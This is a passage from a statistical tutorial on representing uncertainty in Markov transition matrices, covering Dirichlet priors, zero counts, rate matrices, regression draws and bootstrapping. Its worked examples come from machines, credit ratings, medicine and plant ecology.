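| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.872 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.864 | 0.107 | 0.029 |

The choice of prior changes the estimated probability of staying in the working state by at most half a standard error, but it raises the estimated probability of sudden failure, which is based on only two events, by almost 50%. With thousands of transitions in every cell, all four rows of the table would give nearly the same estimates.

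### Drawing a whole row

Dividing gamma variables by their total draws from exactly this posterior. Let xⱼ be independent gamma variables with shape aⱼ = nⱼ + αⱼ and scale 1. Their joint density is proportional to ∏ xⱼ^(aⱼ−1) e^(−xⱼ). Now write each xⱼ as s·pⱼ, where s is their total. The change of variables adds a factor of s^(m−1), and the density splits into two parts:

∏ pⱼ^(aⱼ−1) × s^(a−1) e^(−s), where a is the sum of the aⱼ.

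The first part is the Dirichlet density, and the second depends only on the total, which the division discards. In *Markov model with probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, Cognigni and Sims (2023) rebuild a model of knee replacement whose original analysts used this method in a spreadsheet. They describe the method as an approximation of the Dirichlet distribution, but it is exact.

TreeAge's *Sampling probabilities from a multivariate Dirichlet distribution*, a page of a software manual, describes division by the sum as one way to make several branches add up to 1. If each entry is drawn from its own beta distribution, however, this method makes the spread too small. For example, in a row with two states and counts of 50 and 50, the posterior standard deviation of each probability is 0.050. Two separate beta draws divided by their sum have a standard deviation of only 0.035, because an unusually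 high draw also raises the sum, and the division cancels part of the deviation. Gamma draws have just enough extra variance to offset this loss. For the engineer's working row, using beta draws would make the standard deviations of the probabilities of staying and wearing out about 10% too small.

Health economists also adopted the Dirichlet distribution, to model events with more than two outcomes directly. Briggs, Ades and Price (2003) recommend it in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Trees with Multiple Branches* and use it to generate a complete random transition matrix. The usual advice had been to give each chance event in a model only two branches, so that the probabilities would always sum to one. The engineer would first ask whether a working machine stays working, and then whether one that doesn't becomes worn or failed. Briggs, Ades and Price object that data often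 arrive as a single breakdown across several outcomes, and that splitting them into pairs can complicate the analysis.

The paired version is valid, since drawing from Beta(88, 12) for the first question and Beta(10, 2) for the second reproduces the Dirichlet distribution with parameters 88, 10 and 2. The two approaches differ if the analyst puts a uniform prior on each question. Staying then has a prior mean of one half and the other two outcomes have prior means of one quarter each, so the result depends on the order of the questions.

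### When nobody has seen the transition

Briggs, Ades and Price also showed that a Bayesian approach can handle transitions with a count of zero. Suppose a bank rates its borrowers A, B or C, with default as a fourth state. It has 200 yearly records of A-rated borrowers, and none of them defaulted within the year. The maximum likelihood estimate of the direct default probability is then 0/200, or zero. Borrowers in the model can still default after moving to B or C, but they never default directly from A, however many periods the model runs.

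Simulation based only on the observed data also leaves the probability of default at zero. A bootstrap resamples the 200 records, so if they contain no defaults, neither will any resample. Lowe, Bruno and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Models of Transitions between Coral Reef States*, avoided the bootstrap for this reason: it would suggest no uncertainty about the zero when a wide range of values might be plausible. Dirichlet draws based on the raw counts have the same flaw, since they are built from gamma variables, and a gamma variable with a mean of zero is always zero.

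Any positive prior weight on default makes its estimated probability positive. With four states, the posterior mean of the yearly default probability is 1/204 under the uniform prior, 0.5/202 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.25/201 under a total weight of 1 shared equally among the states. The table gives the resulting 20-year default risk for a borrower who faces the same probability every year.

| Prior | Mean yearly probability | 20-year risk at that mean | Median of the draws | 97.5th percentile of the draws |
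|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.49% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 30% |
| Jeffreys | 0.25% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 22% |
| Total weight of 1 | 0.12% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 16% |

The same 200 records give risks that differ by a factor of almost four. (Averaging the risk over the draws, instead of plugging in the mean, gives 9.0%, 4.6% and 2.4%.) The medians differ by a factor of 15, while the upper ends differ by a factor of less than two. Under the shared weight, the risk is close to zero in most draws and very high in a few, so hardly any draws have a risk near the mean.

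Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in a medical example. A new X-ray contrast agent had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. Under symmetric beta priors with weights between 0 and 1, the 95th percentile of the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. With only 10 patients, it could reach 24%. They conclude that priors usually called noninformative are highly informative when the count is zero.

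A popular alternative is the rule of three, which takes 3/n as an upper 95% confidence bound after n trials without an event. For the bank this gives 1.5% a year. The 95th percentile under the uniform prior is almost the same, but *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that few common default priors agree with the rule. According to Tasche (2013), many banks use upper confidence bounds for portfolios with few defaults and often argue with supervisors about the confidence level. Tasche presents the mean under a uniform prior as an alternative that avoids choosing a confidence level.

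An upper bound is a poor input for a forecast, even for an analyst who wants to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while the posterior mean, 1 in 14,000, gave about 5%. The upper bound was supposed to be cautious, but it made the disease look less likely. Similarly, a high death probability in a Markov model is a cautious assumption for a life insurer but not for a pension fund.

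### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

The prior should give weight only to transitions that are possible. The engineer's worn machines can only stay worn or fail, so only two of the three cells in their row need prior weight. With a uniform prior on those two cells, the counts of 30 and 10 give a Beta(31, 11) distribution for the chance of staying worn. Adding 1 to all three cells would give every worn machine a 2.3% chance of repairing itself each month.

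The opposite mistake is to fix a transition probability at zero because the sample contained no such transitions. *The premarket assessment of the cost-effectiveness of a predictive technology "Straticyte"*, a model of early detection of oral cancer, used data on 107 patients with abnormal tissue. Where a group had no cancer cases, the analysts kept the probability at zero in every draw, reasoning that there was no information about it. That lack of information is a reason to use a wide distribution instead, because a constant zero allows for no uncertainty.

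In ecology, the omission can alter the modelled life cycle. If nobody saw a juvenile plant reach adulthood, fixing that transition probability at zero cuts the adults off from the younger stages. *Effect of prior information on transition probabilities and fertility*, a guide to Tremblay's ecological software *raretrans*, warns of severe consequences for the structure of the matrix and proposes a Dirichlet prior as the remedy. The software's description uses "structural zeros" for transitions that are possible but never observed, the reverse of the term's usual meaning in statistics.

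Telling the two kinds of zero apart takes knowledge of the process, such as whether the bank's rules allow an A-rated borrower to go straight into default.

### Weight adds up across states

The uniform prior adds a weight of 1 for each state in a row, so its influence grows with the number of states. Suppose the bank moves to a scale with 20 states, and the 200 records of one row fall into five of them. The other 15 together receive 15/220, or 6.8%, of the probability under the uniform prior, 3.6% under Jeffreys, and 0.4% under a prior with a total weight of 1 shared among the states. Lowe and colleagues sorted reefs into six states by their cover of coral and algae and used the uniform prior, which adds a weight of 36 over the whole matrix. They had 374 observed transitions for the Great Barrier Reef but only 100 for the Caribbean, where the prior supplied about a quarter of the combined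 weight.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give an extreme example with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds a total of 499 to the counts of the 998 empty categories, so the two categories that contain all the data get a combined probability of 0.8%. A prior weight of 1/1000 per category gives them 50% and 25%, which seems much more reasonable.

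Berger and colleagues also give a more general argument for small weights. If only one probability matters, their preferred posterior adds one half to its count and one half to the combined count of all the others. With more than two states, no common weight does this for every probability. They therefore searched for the weight that comes closest on average, and found about 0.8/m for models with 10 to 1,000 categories and samples of 5 to 500. They recommend 1/m as a convenient approximation.

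Even the shared weight depends on how the analyst lists the states. If the bank splits default into three legal types, none of them observed, the estimated total yearly default probability rises from 0.49% to 1.46% under the uniform prior and from 0.12% to 0.25% under the shared weight, although no borrower has become riskier. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) discusses this problem for the Jeffreys prior, under which an analyst can push the estimated frequencies towards zero by adding empty categories. The bank can avoid the problem by fixing the weight for default as a whole and then dividing it among the three types.

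### The case for each prior

The uniform prior is easy to explain and works well for rows with few states and no very rare moves. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) argues that Berger and colleagues' prior is inadequate when some counts are zero and that there is no need to depart from the uniform one. The bank's example supports part of this criticism, since 200 records hardly justify a median 20-year risk of 0.4%. But the uniform prior is also unrealistic in this example, because before any data it puts the average yearly default probability of an A-rated borrower at 25%.

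The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent results whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or any other scale. Berger and colleagues consider it the best default for most single-parameter models, including the model for a row with two possible destinations. For models with several parameters, they know of no example in which they would recommend it. In a row with three or four states, it is a compromise between the other two defaults, and the compromise gets worse as the number of states grows.

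Sharing a total weight of 1 is the safest default for long rows, where most cells are empty and many of them should stay close to zero. Its drawback is that a cell with a weight below 1 has a density that rises without limit towards zero. *A model of functional thyroid disease status over the lifetime* sets a minimum parameter of 1.05 because smaller values would make 0 or 1 the most likely probability, which is unrealistic for its transitions. Some analysts estimate the weight from the data. *Empirical Bayes approaches to PageRank type algorithms for rating scientific journals* (2017), which deals with a citation matrix full of zeros, describes choosing the weights that make the observed counts most probable. This works better with many rows than with three or four.

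If relevant earlier data exist, an informative prior based on them is usually the best choice for rare events. Suppose other banks recorded 3 defaults in 6,000 borrower-years of comparable loans. Adding these to the bank's own 200 records gives a yearly probability of 3/6,200 and a 20-year risk of about 1%, with 2.3% as the upper end of the 95% interval. If the bank doubts that the loans are comparable, it can count each outside record as a tenth of a record, which doubles the upper end to 4.6%. The factor of one tenth is a judgement, as is the choice of a uniform prior, but it is easier for the banker to discuss with colleagues.

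The strength of such a prior can also come from the data. *Concise network models of memory dynamics reveal explainable patterns in path data* estimates how the next step depends on the last two states, which leaves many rows with few observations. Its prior pulls each row towards the rates for the last state alone, most strongly where data are scarce. If there is no other basis for choosing the prior's strength, the method tries different values and keeps the one that best predicts observations left out of the fit.

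A prior's shape matters as well as its mean. Winkler and colleagues knew that an older contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and for a new agent they chose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. These conditions gave Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk fell sevenfold, to 0.022%. That is too large a drop for such weak evidence, since 167 patients would pass without a reaction 78% of the time even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one. The estimate fell so far because the prior's weight for a reaction, 0.042, concentrates the prior near zero. A prior with the same mean but a weight of 1 for a reaction would give an estimate of 0.12%.

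### Reporting how much the choice matters

*Using informative prior based on expert opinion in Bayesian estimation* (Vokó, Bitter and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful example of how to check the prior. It compared two schizophrenia drugs, cariprazine and risperidone, in a model with eight levels of illness, and estimated the transition matrices in three ways: with unobserved transitions left at zero, with a flat prior, and with a prior that averaged the opinions of three psychiatrists. Each row of the expert prior had the weight of one patient. The published estimates imply that each row of the flat prior had the same total weight, with one eighth on each state.

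The prior made no practical difference in well-observed rows. Risperidone patients in the second state stayed there in 81.0% of 121 weekly observations, and the posterior mean was 80.4% with the flat prior and 80.7% with the expert prior. The mildest state had only two observations, both of patients who stayed, and the posterior mean probability of staying was 71% with the flat prior and 94% with the expert prior. Nobody was observed in the two most severe states, so the posterior there was the same as the prior. The flat prior gave each of the eight destinations a probability of 12.5%, while the psychiatrists expected about 46% of patients in these states to stay.

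The final result barely changed. Cariprazine's estimated benefit was 0.0260 quality-adjusted life years with the zeros, 0.0243 with the flat prior and 0.0253 with the expert prior. The standard deviation from the model's earlier probabilistic analysis was 0.014, about eight times the largest of these differences. Few patients entered the states with poor data during the period modelled, so errors there had little effect on the result. A forecast of how many patients become severely ill would probably have depended much more on the prior.

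Analysts should therefore test the prior on the forecast they will publish, including both ends of its interval. For a row with zeros, running the simulation once with the uniform prior and once with prior weights that sum to 1 across the row takes a few minutes and covers most of the disagreement among the default priors. The bank could report that none of 200 borrowers defaulted, and that the upper end of the interval for the 20-year risk is 30% under one prior and 16% under the other. It could also run the model with a whole set of priors and report the range of results. Publishing a table of the counts and prior weights, which *Population projections from holey matrices* (2021) recommends for reproducibility, lets readers repeat the calculation with their own prior.

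### When the rows can be drawn separately

So far each row has had its own Dirichlet distribution, independent of the others. This approach goes back at least to *Sensitivity of Estimates of Markov Transition Matrices to Perturbations and Sampling Error* (Wasserman, 1981), which put Dirichlet distributions on the errors in each row and treated the rows as independent for simplicity. The form of the likelihood supports this choice, because under the Markov assumption the probability of the whole log is a product with one factor per row, even if the same machine contributes to several rows. If the prior is also such a product, so is the posterior, and drawing each row separately is exact.

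Independent priors on the rows are wrong when learning about one row should change the estimate of another. Suppose the bank has seen no defaults among 200 A-rated borrowers and one among 200 B-rated borrowers. With uniform priors and independent rows, about a quarter of the draws would give A-rated borrowers the higher default probability. If the bank trusts the order of its ratings, it can reject those draws or use a prior that links the rows. *Estimation of An Infinite Dimensional Transition Probability Matrix* (2025) proposes a hierarchical prior in which the rows share a common distribution, so data on one row help estimate the others.

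Rows are also correlated when they share an uncertain input. In the knee-replacement model, computer-assisted surgery reduces the chance of serious complications by the same uncertain proportion in every row. Cognigni and Sims draw that proportion once per run and apply it to the whole matrix. Drawing it separately for each row would let the errors partly cancel, much as redrawing a survival probability every year does.

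For the engineer's fleet, the approximate standard deviation of the failed share after ten months was 10.8 percentage points with independent rows. This is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, which were 9.5 points from the working row and 5.1 from the worn row. If a single cause, such as an unusually mild winter during the inspections, had shifted both rows in the same direction, the contributions would add directly, to as much as 14.6 points.

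## What if the evidence is not a table of counts?

Many analysts don't have a table of transition counts. They may have a regression equation, event dates, individual histories, or only a range from a published article. Each kind of evidence needs its own way of drawing transition matrices, but the rest of the simulation stays the same.

### Regression coefficients

A regression lets a transition probability depend on characteristics such as a machine's age. Suppose the engineer fits a logistic regression to the failures of worn machines, modeling the log-odds of failing next month, ln(p/(1−p)), as b₀ + b₁ × age in years. The estimates are −2.0 for b₀ and 0.30 for b₁, with standard errors of 0.50 and 0.15. A three-year-old worn machine then has log-odds of −1.1, or a failure probability of 25%.

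In large samples the errors in the two coefficients approximately follow a joint normal distribution, and regression software reports their variances and correlation. The correlation here might be −0.9, because a line that starts too high for new machines has to be too flat to fit the older ones. To draw a pair of coefficients, the computer generates two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and calculates

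b₀ = −2.0 + 0.50z₁
b₁ = 0.30 + 0.15 × (−0.9z₁ + √(1 − 0.9²) z₂).

If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, the coefficients are −1.5 and 0.20, and the machine's failure probability is 29%. With more than two coefficients, a standard routine called the Cholesky decomposition finds the multipliers. The drawn coefficients stay fixed for the whole run, although p changes as the machines age.

Ignoring the correlation would make the 95% interval for the failure probability at age three much too wide, at 8% to 55% instead of 18% to 34%.

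If a row has more than two destinations, the engineer can use a multinomial logistic regression. One destination is the reference, and every other destination j has its own linear formula ηⱼ. The probability of moving to j is exp(ηⱼ)/(1 + Σ exp(ηₖ)), and the reference destination gets the remainder, so every draw produces a valid row.

The characteristics that go into the regression may be uncertain too. *Accurately Reflecting Uncertainty When Using Patient-Level Simulation Models* extrapolates the results of a diabetes trial with an existing regression model. It combines uncertainty in the coefficients with uncertainty about the patients' average risk factors, since the trial observed only a finite sample.

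### Transition rates

A continuous-time model can use the dates of moves between states when they are known. It replaces monthly probabilities with transition rates, the expected number of moves per month spent in the starting state. Suppose sensors record 12 wear-outs and 1 sudden failure in 100 machine-months of working time, and 12 failures in 40 machine-months of worn time. Dividing each event count by the time spent in its starting state gives the rates, and each diagonal entry of the rate matrix Q is set so that its row sums to zero.

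| Q, per month | Working | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Worn | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transition matrix for a period of length t is the matrix exponential

P(t) = exp(Qt) = I + Qt + (Qt)²/2 + (Qt)³/6 + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The higher powers account for machines that move more than once within the period.

Analysts usually draw the logarithm of each rate from a normal distribution, which keeps the rate positive. The standard error of the logarithm is about 1/√d for a rate based on d events, so it is 0.29 for the two rates with 12 events and 1 for the rate of sudden failure. One draw might give rates of 0.139 for wear, 0.0067 for sudden failure and 0.238 for the failure of worn machines. The first row of P is then 0.865, 0.114 and 0.021. Although sudden failures occur at a rate of 0.7% a month, 2.1% of working machines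 fail within the month, because most of the machines that fail wear out first. The failed share after ten months, calculated from exp(10Q), is 56%.

The normal approximation is poor for a single event, and when there are no events, the estimated rate is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A gamma distribution handles both cases. Its shape parameter is the number of events plus a prior weight, much as a Dirichlet distribution's parameters are counts plus prior weights.

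Some transition matrices have no valid Q. The engineer's original monthly matrix has one, with rates of 0.123 for wear, 0.005 for sudden failure and 0.288 for the failure of worn machines. But if the counts in the working row had been 88, 11 and 1 instead of 88, 10 and 2, the same calculation would give a sudden-failure rate of −0.007. No continuous-time model with constant rates can produce that matrix. Given how fast machines leave the working and worn states, at least 1.6% of working machines must fail between two inspections, but in this matrix only 1% do. More than four in ten Dirichlet draws based on the engineer's raw counts also have no valid Q, so an analyst who needs rates should draw them directly.

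Yearly credit tables often have no valid Q for a related reason. Top-rated firms can move through lower ratings to default, so a continuous-time model gives them a positive default probability over any period, however short. No valid Q can therefore produce a table in which that probability is zero.

dos Reis, Pfeuffer and Smith (2018), in *Capturing Model Risk and Rating Momentum in the Estimation of Probabilities*, avoid this problem by searching among valid rate matrices for the one that makes the observed yearly transitions most probable. Their data cover 17,097 companies rated by Moody's between 1987 and 2017. They then carry the uncertainty in Q through to default probabilities with the delta method instead of simulation. The variances and covariances of the rates come from how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum: they are the inverse of this curvature, with its sign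 reversed.

The delta method also needs the derivative of the default probability with respect to each rate, which requires differentiating a matrix exponential. For the rate from state a to state b, dos Reis and colleagues build a matrix with twice as many rows and columns as Q. It has Q in both diagonal blocks, zeros in the lower left block, and a matrix E in the upper right block. E has 1 in cell (a, b), −1 in cell (a, a) because raising the rate also raises the total rate of leaving a, and zeros elsewhere. When the large matrix is multiplied by t and exponentiated, the upper right block of the result contains the derivatives of all the transition probabilities with respect to that rate.

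The method is fast and works for any horizon, which is useful to banks because the accounting standard IFRS 9 requires them to estimate expected losses over the whole life of some loans. It handles rare transitions poorly. The 95% interval for the rate from Ca, the rating just above default, to the much better Baa runs from −0.001 to 0.006, although a rate cannot be negative. The calculation also leaves out rates whose estimates shrink to zero, so the intervals are computed as if those rates were known to be zero.

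dos Reis and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data from a known Q, with 250 companies in each rating and up to 50 years of observations. Most errors shrank as the data accumulated, but the error for the move from Ba to Ca grew. Until the first such move occurred, the estimate was close to zero and seemed precise. The early intervals were narrow because the event had not happened yet, not because the data had established that it was rare.

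### Resampling whole histories

If the analyst has a file of individual histories, they can use the bootstrap without a formula for the errors. For each run, the computer draws N units at random, with replacement, from the N units in the file and keeps each one's complete history. It then estimates a transition matrix from this resample and uses it as the draw for that run.

Some units appear more than once in a resample and others not at all. Because each resample produces a complete matrix, the bootstrap also preserves any links between the errors in different rows.

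Resampling single transitions instead of whole histories treats all transitions as independent, which they may not be. Suppose 100 transitions come from 20 patients who contribute five each, and any two transitions of the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an estimated probability is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large as for independent transitions, and the standard error is 34% larger. Resampling patients accounts for this correlation. If the Markov assumption holds exactly and all patients share the same probabilities, the two methods give similar intervals, so resampling whole histories has little disadvantage even then.

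Schuermann and Hanson (2004), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default*, applied the bootstrap to 22 years of Standard & Poor's ratings, covering 6,776 American companies and 842 defaults. They compared two estimators:

- The cohort estimator compares each firm's rating at the start and end of the year and divides the number of moves by the number of firms in the starting rating.
- The duration estimator divides all moves by the time firms spent in each rating, then converts the resulting rates into yearly probabilities.

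If a firm starts the year at A, drops to BBB in June and ends at BB, the cohort estimator records one move from A to BB. The duration estimator uses the two downgrades and the time spent in each rating.

No firm rated AAA, AA+ or AA at the start of a year defaulted during that year, so the cohort estimates of default probability for these ratings are zero. The duration estimates are positive, between 0.02 and 0.71 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

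The usual analytic interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table compares its standard error with the spread of the duration estimates over 10,000 resamples. The Wald column is √(p(1−p)/n), calculated from the mean estimates and firm-years that Schuermann and Hanson publish. All figures are in basis points.

| Rating | Yearly default probability | Wald standard error | Bootstrap standard deviation |
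|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.033 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| AA | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| A | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| BBB | 10.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| BB | 62.7 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| B | 470 | 23 | 21 |
| CCC | 4,230 | 161 | 184 |

The bootstrap gives much narrower intervals than the Wald formula for the best ratings. The Wald formula uses only direct defaults, while the duration estimator derives the default probability of an AAA firm from downgrades, which are far more common. This precision depends on the Markov assumption, which is violated because recently downgraded firms are more likely to be downgraded again. For BBB, the bootstrap interval runs from about 6 to 15 basis points, but the cohort estimates for BBB+, BBB and BBB− lie between 36 and 46. Both estimators use the same ratings, so the choice between them matters more here than the sampling error in either.

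The bootstrap can also show how much an estimate depends on a single firm. The distribution of resampled default probabilities for AA has several separate peaks. Schuermann and Hanson traced them to TICOR Mortgage Insurance, which fell from AA to CCC in December 1985. Each peak corresponds to a different number of times TICOR appears in a resample. In a large file, any given firm is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37% and more than once in the rest.

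For a direct comparison of interval methods, they used the cohort estimate for BB-rated firms in 2002, when about 2.8% of 531 firms defaulted. They included the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds roughly two defaults and two survivals to the data before applying the Wald formula. The 95% intervals, in basis points, were:

| Method | Independent defaults | Correlation of 1% | Correlation of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
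| Wald | 142 to 423 | 0 to 636 | 0 to 762 |
| Agresti–Coull | 168 to 465 | 38 to 938 | 0 to 1,333 |
| Bootstrap | 150 to 434 | not calculated | not calculated |

If defaults are independent, the three methods give similar interval widths, between 282 and 297 basis points. A small correlation between firms matters far more than the choice of method. If every pair of firms has a default correlation of ρ, then n firms carry as much information as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 1% makes 531 firms equivalent to 84 independent ones, and 2% makes them equivalent to 46. Resampling firms doesn't account for this correlation, because it treats the firms as independent even if a recession hit all of them together.

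Schuermann and Hanson tested whether neighbouring ratings could be told apart by counting how often the better one had the higher default probability in a resample. This happened in 70% of resamples for AA and AA−, 18% for A+ and A, and 32% for BBB and BBB−. For every neighbouring pair from BB downwards, it happened in fewer than one in a thousand. Among whole letter grades, only the pair AA and A failed the test. Half of the 16 neighbouring pairs failed at the 5% level over the full period, but only four failed when the calculation used recessions alone. Schuermann and Hanson conclude that a bank wanting more grades should split the risky ones. Splitting the safe grades further would add default probabilities that could not be ranked even with 22 years of data.

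### A bootstrap with half the participants

The size of the resample affects the width of the interval. *Modelling temporal dynamics of suicidal ideation and behaviour* uses 100 resamples drawn with replacement, each with half as many participants as the study. Halving the sample size makes the standard error √2 times as large, so the estimates spread out 41% more than they should. Dividing the estimates' standard deviation by √2 would correct this. Drawing half the participants without replacement would need no correction, because the effects of the smaller sample and the lack of repeats offset each other almost exactly.

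The article describes its 95% intervals as t-based intervals around the mean of the resamples and doesn't mention a correction. If the half-width is about two standard deviations, the intervals are 41% too wide. If the standard deviation is first divided by the square root of the number of observations (here √100), as is normal in a t-interval for a mean, the intervals are only about a seventh of the correct width.

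The results point to the second reading. At age 11–12, active suicidal ideation was the most serious thing that 344 children reported, and about 90 of them also reported self-injury without suicidal intent. The estimated probability of suicidal behaviour a year later was 6% for those 90 and 4% for the other 254. Ordinary standard errors for these estimates are about 2.5 and 1.2 percentage points, so correct 95% intervals would overlap heavily. Yet the article reports non-overlapping intervals in all its comparisons of this kind. Dividing by √100 would explain this, because it would make the half-widths about 0.7 and 0.3 points. Intervals calculated this way measure how precisely the average of the resamples has been computed, so they become narrower with more resamples even if no more children take part.

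### Published ranges and expert judgement

Often the only evidence is a published estimate and its range. Suppose a study reports a yearly probability of 0.20 with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.30. The interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.046. The two parameters of a beta distribution with mean m and standard error s add up to m(1−m)/s² − 1, which is about 75 here. Splitting this total in the ratio 20 to 80 gives Beta(15, 60), whose 95% interval is also about 0.12 to 0.30. The published range is therefore about as informative as 15 events among 75 patients.

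For a relative risk, analysts usually choose a lognormal distribution and calculate its standard error from the logarithms of the interval's limits. The treatment effect in the hesim tutorial, about 0.8 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.91, has a standard error of 0.063 on the log scale. If the study covers a different period from the model, the analyst should convert each draw to the model's period. At a constant rate, a five-year risk of 20% corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − 0.8^(1/5) = 4.4%, not the 4% that dividing by five gives.

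An expert can provide a best estimate and a range, just as an article can. The question must be about the average probability. If a doctor is asked how many of the next ten patients will relapse, the answer will include process uncertainty, and a simulation that moves patients at random would count that uncertainty twice. Published standard deviations can cause a similar error, because they may describe differences between patients rather than uncertainty about the average.

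Sometimes the analyst makes up a range. *OM-85 BV in pediatric recurrent respiratory tract infections*, a cost study of a treatment for children, varies the transition probabilities by 25% either way. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring Mobile App* varies them from half to double their estimates where the literature gives no standard deviation. Such ranges can show which inputs matter, but sampling from them doesn't produce a meaningful 95% interval.

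In the engineer's matrix, for example, a range of 25% above and below each estimate would let the probability of staying in the working state reach 1.10, which is impossible. Sampling uniformly from this range gives a standard deviation of 0.036 for the failure of worn machines, about half the actual standard error, and 0.003 for sudden failures, a fifth of the actual standard error. Both standard deviations would be the same if the log were a hundred times longer. Sampling uniformly from half to double the estimate also shifts the forecast, because the average draw is 25% above the estimate.

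*Probabilistic sensitivity analysis on Markov models with uncertain transition probabilities* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two sampling methods and applies them to treatment guidelines for type 2 diabetes. The model follows patients' levels of glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The first method defines a set of allowed values for each row of the transition matrix and samples uniformly from it, independently of the other rows. The second draws the rows from the joint normal distribution of their maximum likelihood estimates, restricted to non-negative probabilities that sum to 1 in each row.

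Uniform sampling makes sense only if the range comes from evidence. An earlier dissertation on the same disease, *Robust Optimal Control for Medical Treatment Decisions* (Zhang, 2014), derived its ranges from confidence intervals based on the records of 272 women and 377 men. Even with such ranges, uniform sampling makes values at the edge as likely as values near the estimate. For a single probability, sampling uniformly from a 95% interval gives a standard deviation 13% larger than the standard error. Zhang's intervals are designed to hold for the entire matrix at once, which generally requires wider ranges. If a range extends three standard errors on either side of the estimate, the standard deviation is 73% too large.

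The choice of range may still have little effect on a particular result. With the least favourable matrix in Zhang's set, men's expected quality-adjusted life years before a first complication or death fell only from 64.49 to 64.40.

The restricted normal distribution is the better choice when the analyst has counts, since its spread reflects the sample size, but it works poorly for rare events. For the engineer's sudden failures, cutting off negative values raises the average from 0.020 to 0.022. A transition with a count of zero has an estimated variance of zero, so every draw gives it a probability of zero. Dirichlet draws with prior weights avoid both problems and are just as easy to program.

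### Inputs shared between rows

Rows that share an uncertain input, as in the knee-replacement model, must be drawn together. Such dependence also arises in continuous-time models. If worn machines fail faster than the engineer thought, the failure probability rises in the worn row of P. It also rises in the working row, because more machines wear out and fail within the same month. Drawing Q once and calculating P from it preserves this link, which is lost if we calculate an interval for each entry of P and then draw the rows separately.

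Relative risks have the same effect. Suppose the engineer buys a cheaper lubricant that multiplies all probabilities of wear and failure by an unknown factor θ. The best estimate of θ is 1, with a standard error of 0.2. Using the slopes of the forecast after ten months, the contributions of θ to its standard deviation, in percentage points, are:

| Forecast | Through the working row | Through the worn row | One θ for both rows | Separate θ for each row |
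|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed share | +6.9 | +3.7 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| Worn share | +0.7 | −3.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The two contributions share one θ, so they add with their signs, and drawing θ separately for each makes the interval for the failed share 26% too narrow.

For the worn share, however, separate draws make the interval about 27% too wide. A higher θ makes more working machines wear out but also removes worn machines faster, and separate draws leave out this offset. Separate draws can therefore make intervals too narrow or too wide, even for two forecasts from the same model.

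Each shared quantity must therefore be drawn only once per run. The HIV model in heemod defines the relative risk of 0.509 as a separate parameter because the software can only redraw parameters defined this way.

### From the matrix to other results

The effect of using realistic draws depends on which result the analyst wants. Jones and Simmonds (2026), in *When does sampling uncertainty matter in matrix population models?*, studied this in plants, using 695 published matrices from 31 studies. Unlike the transition matrices described so far, population matrices also include reproduction. An entry can be the number of seedlings per adult plant, so it may exceed 1, and the entries for one starting stage need not sum to 1.

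For each matrix, Jones and Simmonds made 2,000 draws, using multinomial distributions for survival and growth and Poisson distributions for the number of new plants. In one Swedish population of the herb *Agrimonia eupatoria*, the estimates for each stage came from 9 to 47 plants. The 95% interval for the population's growth rate ran from a 17% yearly decline to a 1% yearly increase, and the 95% interval for life expectancy ran from 3.5 to 18.2 years.

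Sampling error had little effect on comparisons of growth rates across populations but a large effect on comparisons of lifespans. For life expectancy after maturity, the variance from sampling was 1.93 times the variance from all other sources. For the shape of the mortality curve, which describes whether death rates rise or fall with age, the ratio was 3.31. This implies sampling accounts for about three quarters of the variation in shape, although the preprint's discussion puts it at nearly half.

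The growth rate is more stable because it averages over all transitions, so some errors cancel. Life expectancy can depend heavily on a single survival probability. The engineer's machines stay in the working state for an average of 1/(1 − 0.88) = 8.3 months, and changing 0.88 by one standard error makes that 6.6 or 11.4 months. The formula is even more sensitive near 100% survival. Of the 68 matrices in the lifespan comparison, 31 had a stage in which every observed plant survived, which, taken literally, means that plants in that stage never die.

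Including sampling error also changed one of the scientific results. Jones and Simmonds tested whether longer-lived plants have death rates that rise more steeply with age. The probability of a positive relationship was 15% when they treated the published matrices as exact and 77% when they allowed for sampling error. In a study of how temperature affects the number of seedlings, including sampling error changed the estimated effect by only 8% and widened its interval by 11%.

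Jones and Simmonds advise particular caution when a stage has fewer than 20 individuals or a survival probability above 95% or below 5%. Their intervals cover only parameter uncertainty. They pooled the samples from populations observed over several years, so the intervals leave out variation between years. Most published matrices do not allow even this calculation. Of the 86 studies they first selected, only 26 provided usable data, mainly because the others did not report enough about how many plants were used to estimate each transition.

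## Are the intervals calibrated when the model is right?

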